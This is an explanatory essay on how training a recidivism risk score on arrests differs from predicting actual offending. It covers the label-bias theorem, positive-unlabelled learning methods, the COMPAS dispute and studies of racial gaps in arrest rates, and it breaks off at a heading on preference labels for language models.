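Developers usually assume that an extra feature can't do much harm, because a good algorithm will ignore it if it's useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail when the label differs from the concept. Their theorem compares two models that both predict the label as well as their features allow. The simple model uses features X and outputs E[Y | X]. The complex one adds further features Z and outputs E[Y | X, Z], written Ŷ below. Taking the complex model's mean squared error on the *concept* and subtracting the simple model's gives

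(error of complex model on Y\*) − (error of simple model on Y\*) = G − 2C

where

G = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] and C = E[Cov(Ŷ, Y\* | X)].

G is how much the extra features improve prediction of the label. It is never negative, and is positive whenever the two models differ. C measures whether the extra features move the score in the same direction as Y\*. Among people with the same X, C is positive if those the complex model scores higher tend to have higher Y\*, and negative if they tend to have lower Y\*.

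When label and concept are the same thing, C equals G, so the difference is −G and the extra features help by exactly as much as they improve prediction of the label. When label and concept differ, C can fall below G. Once it is less than half of G, the simple model is better. If C is zero or negative, the simple model wins whatever the size of G. In the two-neighbourhood example, G is 0.00256 and C is −0.00086, so G − 2C is 0.0043, which is the gap between 0.0905 and 0.0862. (The theorem measures error against what people actually did, and the example against their probability of doing it. The difference between the models is the same either way.)

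A corollary gives a simpler condition for when Z is a single feature and the complex model's output is f(X) + cZ, with c a nonzero constant. Suppose that among people with the same X, Z is on average positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the concept, or the reverse. Then leaving Z out strictly reduces the error on the concept. The same holds if Z has zero average correlation with the concept, as neighbourhood does among the people with an arrest in the first period.

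For the straight-line case, the theorem also gives a rule of thumb that a feature is worth including only if its slope for the concept has the same sign as its slope for the label and is at least half as large. A feature can therefore be a real sign of higher risk and still make the model worse, if its slope for arrest is more than twice its slope for crime.

A feature that has nothing to do with crime can easily get the wrong sign, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed district has probably offended less than the one from a lightly policed district, because heavy policing leads to more arrests per offence. If past behaviour predicts future behaviour, that person is also less likely to reoffend, but more likely to be caught if they do. A model trained to predict arrests learns only the second effect and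 raises that person's score.

In the supplement to their paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work this out in a model with five variables, all scaled to mean 0 and variance 1: the neighbourhood's level of policing, behaviour in two periods and arrests in two periods. The strength of the link from policing to arrests is α, from behaviour to arrests γ, and from neighbourhood to behaviour β, while δ is the carry-over in behaviour. If β = 0, the covariance between policing level and future behaviour, given past arrests, is −αγδ. They set α, γ and δ to 0.4, which gives −0.064. The corresponding covariance with future arrests is about +0.31. At these settings, the theorem implies that it is better to leave neighbourhood out until β reaches roughly 0.38, nearly the strength of the direct link from policing to arrests. The exact figure depends on an artificial model, but it shows that even features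 relevant to crime can pose this danger.

Next they turned to real records. They took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019, restricted to people recorded as Black or non-Hispanic white, and trained two models on real rearrests. The simple model used age and number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" district, meaning one with a disproportionate number of arrests. Nobody knows who in this group reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. Each person's chance of reoffending was

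logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is a number that they varied. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a simulated chance of 43 percent outside a high-policing district. With ρ = −0.5, the same person has a 31 percent chance inside one.

They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. When ρ was negative, the simple model did better at picking out simulated reoffenders. The complex model did better once ρ was sufficiently positive. (The same authors find a similar advantage for a simpler model in health data, where a better measure of the concept exists.)

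The simulation shows what follows from each value of ρ, but ρ itself can't be estimated from the arrest records. The simulation also favours rearrest as a label in one respect, because the researchers chose the intercept and the coefficients for age and past arrests to resemble those from a regression on actual rearrests. Simulated offending therefore depends on age and criminal history in much the same way as rearrest does. If police also watch people with long records more closely, past arrests would have the same defect as neighbourhood, and both models would share it.

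Some kinds of label error are no reason to leave features out of a model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features can only help if the label equals the concept plus noise that is independent of every feature. Their theorem gives the same result when the detection rate is a constant c. Both G and C shrink, but C shrinks less, and G − 2C stays negative.

The harm a distorted label does also depends on the other features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that added label bias to several datasets and measured the resulting unfairness between groups. The effect was larger where the features were strong proxies for group membership, and removing correlated features could reduce it. In the COMPAS data, where such proxies were weak, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference to the fairness measure. A biased label therefore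 does not always produce a large gap between groups. But this result concerns one measure of fairness, and a model can treat groups alike while ranking people within them badly.

### Three worlds with the same arrests

To apply the corollary, a developer needs two correlations. The correlation between the feature and the label can be computed from the data, but the correlation between the feature and the concept can't. It is tempting to think that a cleverer analysis of the same data would reveal it. The argument that it would not has four premises:

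1. The developer has the features X and the label Y for each person, and no other information.
2. Every test the developer can run on the model, including held-out accuracy, calibration and AUC, uses only X and Y. Two worlds that produce the same combinations of X and Y equally often will therefore give the same results on every test.
3. For a given population, how often each combination occurs depends only on the product P(Y\* = 1 | X) · d(X).
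4. Different pairs of offending and detection rates have the same product. A rearrest rate of 0.22 fits offending of 0.44 with detection of 0.5, and it also fits offending of 0.22 with detection of 1.

The developer therefore cannot tell from X and Y whether the model's scores track reoffending. The table below illustrates this with different possible worlds for the two-neighbourhood example. Each person's chance of arrest in each period is the same in every world, so the arrest data are the same too. The pairs in the second and third columns are the offending probabilities of the high-rate and low-rate halves. The last column gives the chance of reoffending among people with no arrest in the first period.

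| World | Offending in A | Offending in B | Detection in A, B | Reoffending in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.44, 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.05 | 1, 1 | 0.22, 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.237 |

In World 2 the model is exactly right about reoffending. In World 3 its scores are half what they should be but in the correct order, while in World 1 the order is wrong. A court that trusted the scores would make good decisions in one of these worlds and bad ones in another, and it could not tell from its files which world it was in.

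Specialists in positive-unlabelled learning accept the conclusion. Bekker and Davis call the problem "ill-defined" when detection varies in an unknown way, because a missing label can mean either a low chance of being positive or a low chance of being labelled. They note that a solution like World 2, where detection always equals 1, fits the data perfectly. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) call recovering the true probability from the product "clearly impossible in general". Fogliato and colleagues similarly note that the data generally can't rule out that all the people who reoffended without an arrest had the lowest scores, or that all of them had the highest.

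Richer data of the same kind may not help. Adding people would only make the estimate of the product more precise. Adding features would split the population into finer groups, but each group would have its own unknown detection rate. Following people for longer doesn't necessarily help either, since the three worlds already agree over two periods. The data set a lower limit on the true rate in A only if there are no false arrests. In that case, reoffending can't be rarer than rearrest, so the true rate is at least 0.22.

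Hardly anyone would take World 2 seriously, because it is well known that police miss many crimes. That is a good reason to reject it, but it comes from outside the two columns. Under this argument, a developer can still make further assumptions about detection or measure something else.

### What would break the tie

Assuming constant detection would rule out World 1 and every other world where detection differs between A and B. It would not determine the overall detection rate, but the developer could find that by checking the true outcomes for a small random sample. Some methods instead estimate the rate from the data by assuming that some people in the population are certain to be positive. If people of a certain kind definitely reoffend and police arrest 40 percent of them, the detection rate must be 0.4. But the developer is worried that detection does vary. In experiments by Bekker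 and Davis, wrongly assuming constant detection made classifiers worse.

They propose a weaker assumption, that detection can vary but only with features the developer can list. For courts, that might mean detection depends only on neighbourhood. This assumption alone doesn't distinguish between the three worlds, because it holds in all of them. It becomes sufficient if each neighbourhood also contains some people who are certain to reoffend. A similar assumption can be reasonable elsewhere. Any web page with a "buy" button is commercial, for example, whatever the person who chose the pages to label was looking at. It is hard to think of an equivalent for reoffending, because no combination of age and criminal record makes a new crime certain.

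Bekker and Davis relax this requirement in practice. Their algorithm alternates between estimating who is positive and estimating detection, and lowers its detection estimates a little on each round to steer away from the solution in which detection is always 1. This helps if it moves the estimates closer to the truth, but the data don't show whether it does.

Furmańczyk and colleagues instead assume that offending and detection each follow a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features. They prove that only one pair of logistic curves can produce the observed product, provided the features vary freely enough. But the proof doesn't determine which curve describes offending and which describes detection. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) has the same ambiguity.

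An analyst might recover one curve that rises with policing and another that falls with age, but be unable to tell from the data whether the first describes crime or arrest. This is a serious weakness for a court. Furmańczyk and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the offending curve has the larger coefficients in total, but a criminologist would want evidence for that assumption. The method also requires the curves to have exactly the assumed shape. It cannot identify the curves if the only feature is which of two neighbourhoods a person lives in, because countless pairs of logistic curves fit two points.

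Extra information about individual cases can replace some of these assumptions. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) adds a confidence value for each labelled case, which is the probability that a case with those features is positive. The chance of getting a label can be estimated from the data, and dividing it by the confidence gives the detection rate. The method then gives more weight to labelled cases of a kind that is likely to be positive but rarely gets a label. The best attainable ranking is still correct if the confidence values put the cases in the right order, even if they aren't accurate probabilities.

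Kumagai and colleagues point to fields where such values already exist, such as radiologists' ratings of how likely a scan is to show cancer, and demonstrate the method on eight real datasets. In the recidivism case, someone would have to rank arrested people by how likely people like them are to reoffend, without being influenced by how heavily police patrol their neighborhoods, and anyone who could do that reliably could already provide much of what the court wanted from the model.

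Another approach is to measure the concept several times in different ways. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) works with several imperfect labels whose errors are independent of each other once the truth and the other variables in the analysis are known. From the pattern of agreement between the labels, usually at least three, an analyst can work out how often each one is 1 when the truth is 1 and how often it is 1 when the truth is 0. Call these rates η₁ and η₀. The analyst then replaces each label with

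(label − η₀) / (η₁ − η₀)

which equals the truth on average. In neighbourhood A, where η₁ is 0.5 and η₀ is 0, an arrest counts as 2 and no arrest as 0. With a rearrest rate of 0.22, the average is 0.44, the correct rate of reoffending.

Criminal records don't supply three such labels. Rearrest, reconviction and reincarceration for a new crime all omit burglaries that police never connect with anyone. Their errors are strongly dependent, so agreement between them would make arrest look more accurate than it is. Confidential interviews and victim reports would be better candidates, but they could also share errors with arrest records, for example if people mostly admit the crimes for which police have already caught them.

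*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) takes a related approach, using additional measurements that depend on the true outcome but not on whatever distorts the main label. For violent crime, these might include hospital admissions for stab wounds, since a victim's need for treatment doesn't depend on how many police officers patrol the street. The records would still have to be linked to the attackers, which hospitals can't do.

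Each of these methods works if its assumption is true. But X and Y alone can't show that detection is constant, that a confidence ranking is right, or that three labels have independent errors. An analyst who reports a corrected recidivism score should therefore say which assumption produced the correction. The analyst could also calculate a range of answers instead of a single one, using bounds on how wrong the label could be.

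### Other problems with the same data

A risk score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to undetected crime, and the remedies differ. Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in the target of a prediction: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between Y and Y\*, and it covers everything discussed so far in this section. The terms vary between papers, which can confuse readers. Fogliato and colleagues use "target variable bias" for measurement error that differs between groups, whereas Guerdan and colleagues use it for all five sources. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call systematic measurement error "label bias".

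Random noise is less of a problem than any of these. If a clerk reverses 5 percent of labels at random, a group with a true rate p gets an average label of 0.05 + 0.9p. The scores move towards the middle but stay in the same order, and the model will learn that order with enough data. Differences in detection are a *structured label error*, a gap between Y and Y\* that varies with features of the case and so doesn't average out.

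Labels can be missing as well as wrong from measurement error, a problem called *selective labels*. Because detention prevents rearrest, the data contain outcomes only for people whom judges released. *Selection bias* arises because judges don't choose at random whom to release. If they have detained most defendants of a certain kind, the model has few examples to learn from and will probably predict badly for that group. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish label bias, where the available outcome stands in for the ideal one, from selection bias, where the available cases differ systematically from the full population.

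*Intervention effects* occur when a past decision changed what people did. Suppose 60 percent of a group would reoffend if left alone, but a court assigned all of them to an intensive support programme and only 30 percent did. A model trained on their records gives similar people a score of 0.3. If an official reads this as low risk and withdraws the support, the true rate returns to 60 percent. According to Coston and colleagues, cited by Guerdan and colleagues, this training underestimates risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help. The relevant risk depends on the decision, so an official allocating support needs to know the risk without it, while a judge considering bail needs to know the risk if the defendant goes free.

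*Confounding* occurs when something absent from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. A judge might release a defendant because an employer came to court and promised a job. If the job also makes a new offence less likely, released defendants will reoffend less often than otherwise similar detained defendants would have if released. The developer can't adjust for the promise if it isn't in the data.

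Two hypothetical cases show how measurement error differs from the other four problems. If courts released everyone and left them alone for two years, selective labels, selection, intervention and confounding would disappear. But the police would still miss crimes more often in B than in A, so the model would still rank the two neighbourhoods in the wrong order. If instead the police detected every crime and made no mistakes, measurement error would disappear, but the data would still contain no outcomes for people in detention. Correcting a recidivism model for selective release therefore makes it a better model of rearrest but does not remove the measurement error.

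Measurement error is also the only one of the five that can arise when decisions don't affect outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues put human annotation, such as rating online comments for toxicity, in this category.

Several of these problems usually occur together, but research on human decision-making with AI has mostly not studied them, alone or in combination. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a prediction model. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as what people cared about, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. Good results from such an experiment may carry over to counting jellybeans in a photograph, a task one of the studies used, but they are weak evidence about bail decisions.

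### A perfect predictor of the label

The Oracle Test, described earlier, helps identify which of these worries apply to a particular tool. Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues proposed it in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), while working on a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model helps county staff decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. It predicts whether the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years.

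Several concerns would remain even if the model predicted foster care placement perfectly. Placement is only a stand-in for severe maltreatment, and it may be a closer one for some racial groups than for others, because people report some families more readily and the county investigates them more often. Chouldechova and colleagues thought this problem was arguably even bigger in recidivism prediction. Call screeners also have to consider matters other than placement. The forecast also wouldn't show why the child was at risk or whether some form of help would have prevented the placement.

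In the two neighbourhoods, even a perfect predictor of arrest could miss many people who reoffend. Among people with no arrest in the first period, the oracle flags exactly the 22 percent in A and the 11.9 percent in B whom police will arrest in the second. Everyone it flags reoffends, since the example has no false arrests. A court that relied on it would release everyone else as safe, but in World 1, 28 percent of those released in A and 40 percent of those released in B would reoffend.

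The test draws attention away from faults that a perfect predictor wouldn't have, such as poor accuracy for a small group, which can matter a great deal in a real tool. It also depends on the imagination of the person running it, and it doesn't estimate how serious each remaining concern is. In World 2, where police catch everyone, the same oracle with the same arrests would clear nobody who went on to reoffend.

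## Whether arrest can stand for offending in risk assessment tools

Researchers can't tell from arrest records alone how closely arrests track crime, but victim surveys, police reports of unsolved crimes and confidential interviews include offences that never led to an arrest. Defenders of risk assessment instruments use such evidence to argue that arrests for violent crime, at least, are a good guide to violent offending. If they are right, a judge can read a forecast of violent rearrest roughly as a forecast of violence. But most developers have trained their tools on a much wider range of arrests.

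### How tool builders chose their outcome

In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin (2017) examined how developers of sentencing tools defined recidivism. Most relied on arrest, and only some explained why.

| Tool | Event counted | Window | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (Canada) | New charge for a violent offence | 5 years | Charges involve less measurement error than convictions |
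| Ohio Risk Assessment System | Arrest for a new crime | 1 year | Later events need a longer study; arrests relate to public safety |
| COMPAS | Any felony or misdemeanour arrest | About 2 years | None |
| Pennsylvania sentencing tool, early version | Rearrest, or return to prison for a technical violation | 3 years | None |

The Ohio researchers also collected data on convictions, probation violations and breaches of institutional rules before settling on arrest. They chose it mainly because waiting for later stages of the justice process would have prolonged the study. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show whether arrest tracks offending.

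The Canadian researchers relied more on their own judgement of what counted as violence. They counted every assault, with or without physical contact, and sexual offences that the state might have classed as nonviolent. They also counted violent acts inside institutions, where some of the people they followed were living, if research assistants thought the same acts would have led to charges outside. Including acts that no police officer had recorded brought the label closer to the concept, but it also made the label depend on the assistants' judgement.

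Eaglin argues that decisions such as which outcome a tool predicts are policy choices, which state officials have often left to developers. States differ in how far they let judges consider acquitted and uncharged conduct at sentencing. A developer who picks arrest as the outcome brings unproven accusations into the sentencing of everyone the tool scores, whatever the state's legislators would have decided.

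Northpointe's documents do not consistently distinguish arrest from offending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes a 2015 guide for COMPAS users that describes the outcome as a new misdemeanor or felony "offense" within two years. The documentation that Jacobs and Wallach quote uses "arrest" instead of "offense". A probation officer who read only the guide would reasonably conclude that the score predicts crimes.

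A Pennsylvania statute sets out the intended concept by asking for an instrument to help evaluate the risk that someone will "reoffend and be a threat to public safety", as quoted in a 2019 notice in the Pennsylvania Bulletin. The draft tool of March 2017 measured this with Pennsylvania arrests, though the Bulletin reported at the time that the state's sentencing commission was reanalysing the data to remove some arrests. According to a law firm's web page, Pittsburgh Criminal Attorney's *Pennsylvania Sentencing Algorithm Explained*, Philadelphia's public defenders persuaded the commission that year to use convictions instead of arrests.

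The Pennsylvania Code defines recidivism as a rearrest for a felony or misdemeanour within three years that results in a conviction. The definition excludes technical violations and any charge brought outside the state courts, so someone who leaves Philadelphia and commits burglaries in New Jersey counts as a non-recidivist. The tool's predictors also count prior convictions, not prior arrests.

The commission's *Risk Assessment* page lists validation studies from 2013 and 2016 and a 2019 external review by Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2024, the Pennsylvania Code still included the tool and required the commission to publish an analysis of the tool's racial impact after the first year of use.

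### The 2016 dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, and that this was the right test of fairness.

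Both sides had described the data correctly. Other researchers then proved that when rearrest rates differ between groups, a tool generally can't satisfy both standards. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another are later rearrested. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of those who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 30 in the second, 12 of them wrongly. Its flags are equally accurate in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who aren't rearrested, it wrongly flags 40 percent of the first group (20 of 50) and only 17 percent of the second (12 of 70), which was ProPublica's complaint.

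Both sides measured errors against rearrest, so neither tested whether COMPAS was fair as a predictor of reoffending. Suppose that another 20 people in the second group committed crimes that police never solved, and that the tool flagged none of them. Each group then has 50 offenders. The tool flagged 30 of them in the first group but only 18 in the second, so it is much more likely to miss an offender from the second group, although the arrest data showed no such difference. If the 12 people it had "wrongly" flagged in the second group were among the unsolved cases, every flag in that group would be correct, and Northpointe's claim that a flag means the same thing in both groups would fail. (In their 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues calculate how far such hidden offenders could shift the error rates.)

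The same difficulty affects attempts to correct a tool. Fogliato and colleagues mention that Pennsylvania's commission compared its tool's scores with recorded recidivism and found that the tool appeared to overestimate risk for white offenders. If police catch white offenders less often than Black offenders, the scores could be too high for rearrest but about right for reoffending. In that case, lowering them would make the tool worse at the task the statute describes.

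ProPublica released its data, which soon became a standard test for new fairness algorithms. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that researchers treat the recorded outcomes as the truth. Some add artificial errors to the labels to test whether their algorithm can handle them, without accounting for the errors already there. Bao and colleagues also point out that COMPAS informed pretrial decisions in Broward County, but the two-year follow-up includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed. An arrest in month 20 may be weak evidence about whether it was safe to release someone for a few months before trial.

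Courts have accepted few grounds for pretrial detention besides preventing flight and violent crime. The usual training labels, rearrest and failure to appear in court, include much more than violent crime and flight. Bao and colleagues cite surveys in which people blamed missed court dates on work, scheduling and transport. A tool that counts every missed date as "flight risk" therefore scores people partly on whether they have a car or a flexible job. A court that wants to improve attendance might do better to send text reminders.

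ProPublica also made a mistake in building the dataset. It left out people without a new arrest if it couldn't follow them for a full two years, but kept people with a new arrest regardless of how long it could follow them. Barenstein (2019) shows in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that this inflates the two-year recidivism rate. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) says the data drew attention to an important problem but are limited as a general benchmark. According to Northpointe, the data also lack several risk factors that COMPAS uses.

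### The case for violent arrests

Few people defend drug arrests as a measure of drug crime. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to say that they use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Robbery victims usually call the police, but police find most drug offences by looking for them, so drug arrests depend heavily on where police look.

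For this reason, researchers who check risk tools for racial bias have increasingly used arrests for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, set out the case for doing so before testing it. Beck and Blumstein, for example, concluded in a 2018 study of state prisons that violent arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime. Three kinds of evidence support this view:

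1. The racial composition of violent offenders, as victims describe them in surveys, roughly matches that of people arrested for violence.
2. Studies of violent crimes known to the police have found that Black offenders are arrested at lower rates than white offenders, which is the opposite of what over-policing would suggest.
3. Police have much less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime than for a minor one.

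The victim surveys are especially useful because they include crimes that nobody reported to the police. If officers were arresting many Black people for violence that others had committed, Black people should make up a larger share of arrests than of the offenders victims describe. Victims can misjudge an attacker's race, but it is hard to see why their mistakes would match the bias in arrests.

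Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) offered a related defence of a risk tool for people on federal probation. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the study, Black people had higher average scores, but criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the difference, and Skeem and Lowenkamp thought racial bias unlikely. This is persuasive only if criminal history is a fair record of past crime. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that a Black man's three past arrests suggested only that he had been living in the city, while the same record made a white man look really bad.

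### Arrest rates in sixteen states

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They used only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, to keep the comparison simple. That left about 3.5 million incidents, most of them simple assaults. For each type of crime, they calculated the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

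| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

In these data, police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault. If a Black man and a white man are equally likely to commit a robbery that police learn about, the white man is more likely to be arrested, so a tool trained on robbery arrests would understate the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. This is the opposite of a common account of bias in risk scores, which holds that police arrest Black people more readily and that a model trained on arrests therefore exaggerates their risk.

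Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

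Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police, often after years of heavy-handed street stops, may be less willing to help them find a suspect. Most of these crimes involve an offender and a victim of the same race, so a low arrest rate for Black offenders also means that many crimes against Black victims lead to no arrest.

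Regression analysis did not settle whether race itself affects the chance of arrest. With controls for factors such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender, white offenders were still more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery, and very slightly more likely for assault. But the estimate changed with the mix of cases. For example, white offenders were less likely to be arrested in rapes and simple assaults with Black victims. An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger held the place, victim and weapon constant by comparing Black and white people who had committed a crime together. Fogliato and colleagues report that in those cases the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested.

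These results weaken each of the three arguments for using violent arrests as a measure of offending, though not equally. The match between surveys and arrests still holds on average, but it can hold nationally even if one city's police solve half as many assaults as another's. The studies of crimes known to police correctly identified the direction of the gap, but they can't show that arrest measures offending equally well across groups, since unequal rates of arrest for these crimes distort the measure whichever group they favour. Limited police discretion explains less than it seemed to. An officer who knows who committed a robbery may have little choice about making an arrest, but most robberies in the data ended without one, often presumably because nobody could identify the robber.

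Police attention can also affect arrests for the most serious crimes. Chicago's police department used an algorithm meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence, as a victim or a perpetrator. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, officers allegedly treated its list as an informal set of suspects, and an evaluation found that the algorithm predicted arrest rather than involvement in shootings.

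Differences between places and between offences may matter more for a risk tool than the average difference between races. A developer who pooled data from all of Tennessee would underestimate reoffending among people from Memphis. Eaglin reports that the developers of Pennsylvania's tool used data from only four of the state's 67 counties, and Northpointe used prisoners from several unnamed institutions in the Northeast. If arrest rates vary as much among those places as they do in Tennessee, a score partly reflects how good the local police were at solving crimes.

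Arrest rates differ just as much between offences. Suppose two men each have a 20 percent chance of committing a violent crime that comes to police attention, but the first would commit an aggravated assault and the second a rape. At the average arrest rates across the 16 states, 63 percent for aggravated assault and 29 percent for rape, their chances of rearrest are about 13 and 6 percent. A model trained on violent rearrest could score the first man at twice the risk of the second, and a judge might then treat the second more leniently than his risk warrants.

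The study counts only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 Americans reported only about two in five violent victimisations. A developer needs the chance that a crime leads to arrest, which is the chance of a report multiplied by the chance of arrest after a report. The table gives only the second factor. Reporting tends to be higher when the victim is Black, which would offset some of the gap. Some arrests were presumably of the wrong person, and some police agencies may not have reported incidents that ended without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. The records also class most Hispanic people as white. These limits do not show that violent arrests are an even sample of violent crime, but they make these arrest rates unsuitable for correcting an individual's score.

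### Matching people on offences instead of arrests

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much bias a comparison based on arrests would miss. They scored 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas, on four tools whose formulas are public and don't include race. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of crime, and found small differences in score.

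They then estimated the crimes that had never led to an arrest. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey that asks people what they have done and whether police have arrested them. For violent and property crimes, they used a national survey of victims. For each type of crime and each combination of age, sex and race, they calculated

crimes = arrests / arrest rate

so that 100 arrests at an arrest rate of 5 percent would imply 2,000 crimes, of which 1,900 had gone unrecorded. Since nobody knows who committed these, they assigned them at random within each group, with more going to people who already had arrests for the same type of crime. Finally, they repeated the comparison, matching people on their estimated crimes instead of their arrests.

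| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The figures are percentages of each tool's scoring range. On the six-point scale for any new arrest, the gap grew from about a twentieth to about a third of a point.

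Two hypothetical men, one Black and one white, illustrate the reason for the increase. Each has committed 20 drug offences. If police catch the Black man one time in ten and the white man one time in twenty, the Black man has two arrests and the white man has one. A tool that adds points for past arrests therefore gives the Black man a higher score. Matching on arrests instead compares the Black man with a different white man, who also has two arrests but has probably committed about 40 offences. Their scores are the same.

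The two studies cover different crimes, so this result need not contradict the finding that police arrest white offenders more often for assault and robbery. The Harris County study includes drug offences and drunk driving, for which the surveys show higher arrest rates for Black men. Zilka and colleagues think these offences are a likely cause of the large gap in the score for any new arrest. The gap in the score for violent arrest is smaller. The direction of the bias in a risk score can therefore depend on which arrests its developer counted.

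The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The main results assign all the estimated crimes to people who already have an arrest record, although many drug users have never been arrested. When the researchers assigned a smaller share to this group, or gave past arrests more weight in deciding who had committed the crimes, the gaps changed but did not disappear. Multiplying the arrest rates for Black people by up to five doubled the gap on the six-point scale to 14.2 percent. The researchers did not test more equal arrest rates, reasoning that this would not increase the harm. A sceptic would most want to see that test, because the arrest rates are national averages and local rates can differ as much as those of Memphis and Nashville.

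The method did not work well for Hispanic people because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate their arrest rates. The researchers used the rates for white people instead. The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people stayed at about 1 percent or less on every tool, but this is weak evidence against hidden bias because it depends on the substituted rates.

### Rare violent arrests or plentiful arrests of any kind

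Violent arrests may be a better guide than drug arrests to the harm that judges worry about, but there are far fewer of them to train on. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a choice between "less plentiful, but more meaningful" data on violent rearrests and more plentiful data on arrests for any offense. A model needs many examples of an outcome to learn which features predict it. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 released people are rearrested, but only 400 for violence. A developer who wants to estimate risk separately for young women with no record may find three or four violent rearrests among them, too few for a reliable estimate.

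Counting every arrest solves this problem but changes what the tool predicts. Someone who is very unlikely to hurt anyone may be very likely to be arrested for possessing drugs, and a tool trained on all arrests will rate that person high risk. A judge concerned about violence may then order detention.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that making such a tool fairer does not have to reduce public safety. They adjusted models trained on the COMPAS data until the models labelled equal shares of Black and other defendants high risk. Accuracy in predicting the recorded outcome fell by about 31 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for everyone else. In their view, this is not a real loss, because the recorded outcome is a biased measure of reoffending and the adjustment corrects for the bias.

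A loss of accuracy in predicting arrests may not be a loss in predicting crime, but that doesn't show that the adjustment improves the prediction of crime. Equal shares of high-risk labels would be correct if both groups reoffended at the same rate and the features were equally informative about each, and the COMPAS data can't establish either condition. The adjustment also assumes that arrests overstate the risk of Black defendants. This is plausible for drug offences, but the evidence from the 16 states suggests that arrests may understate that risk for robbery and assault.

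Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues recommend that developers either account for differences in arrest rates or predict only the type of crime that concerns the court, as some existing tools do for intimate partner violence. A tool limited to one offence avoids mixing crimes that police solve at very different rates, but its developer has even fewer cases to learn from. Differences between jurisdictions would also still affect it. For example, some require police by law to make an arrest after a report of domestic violence.

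## Preference labels in the training of language models

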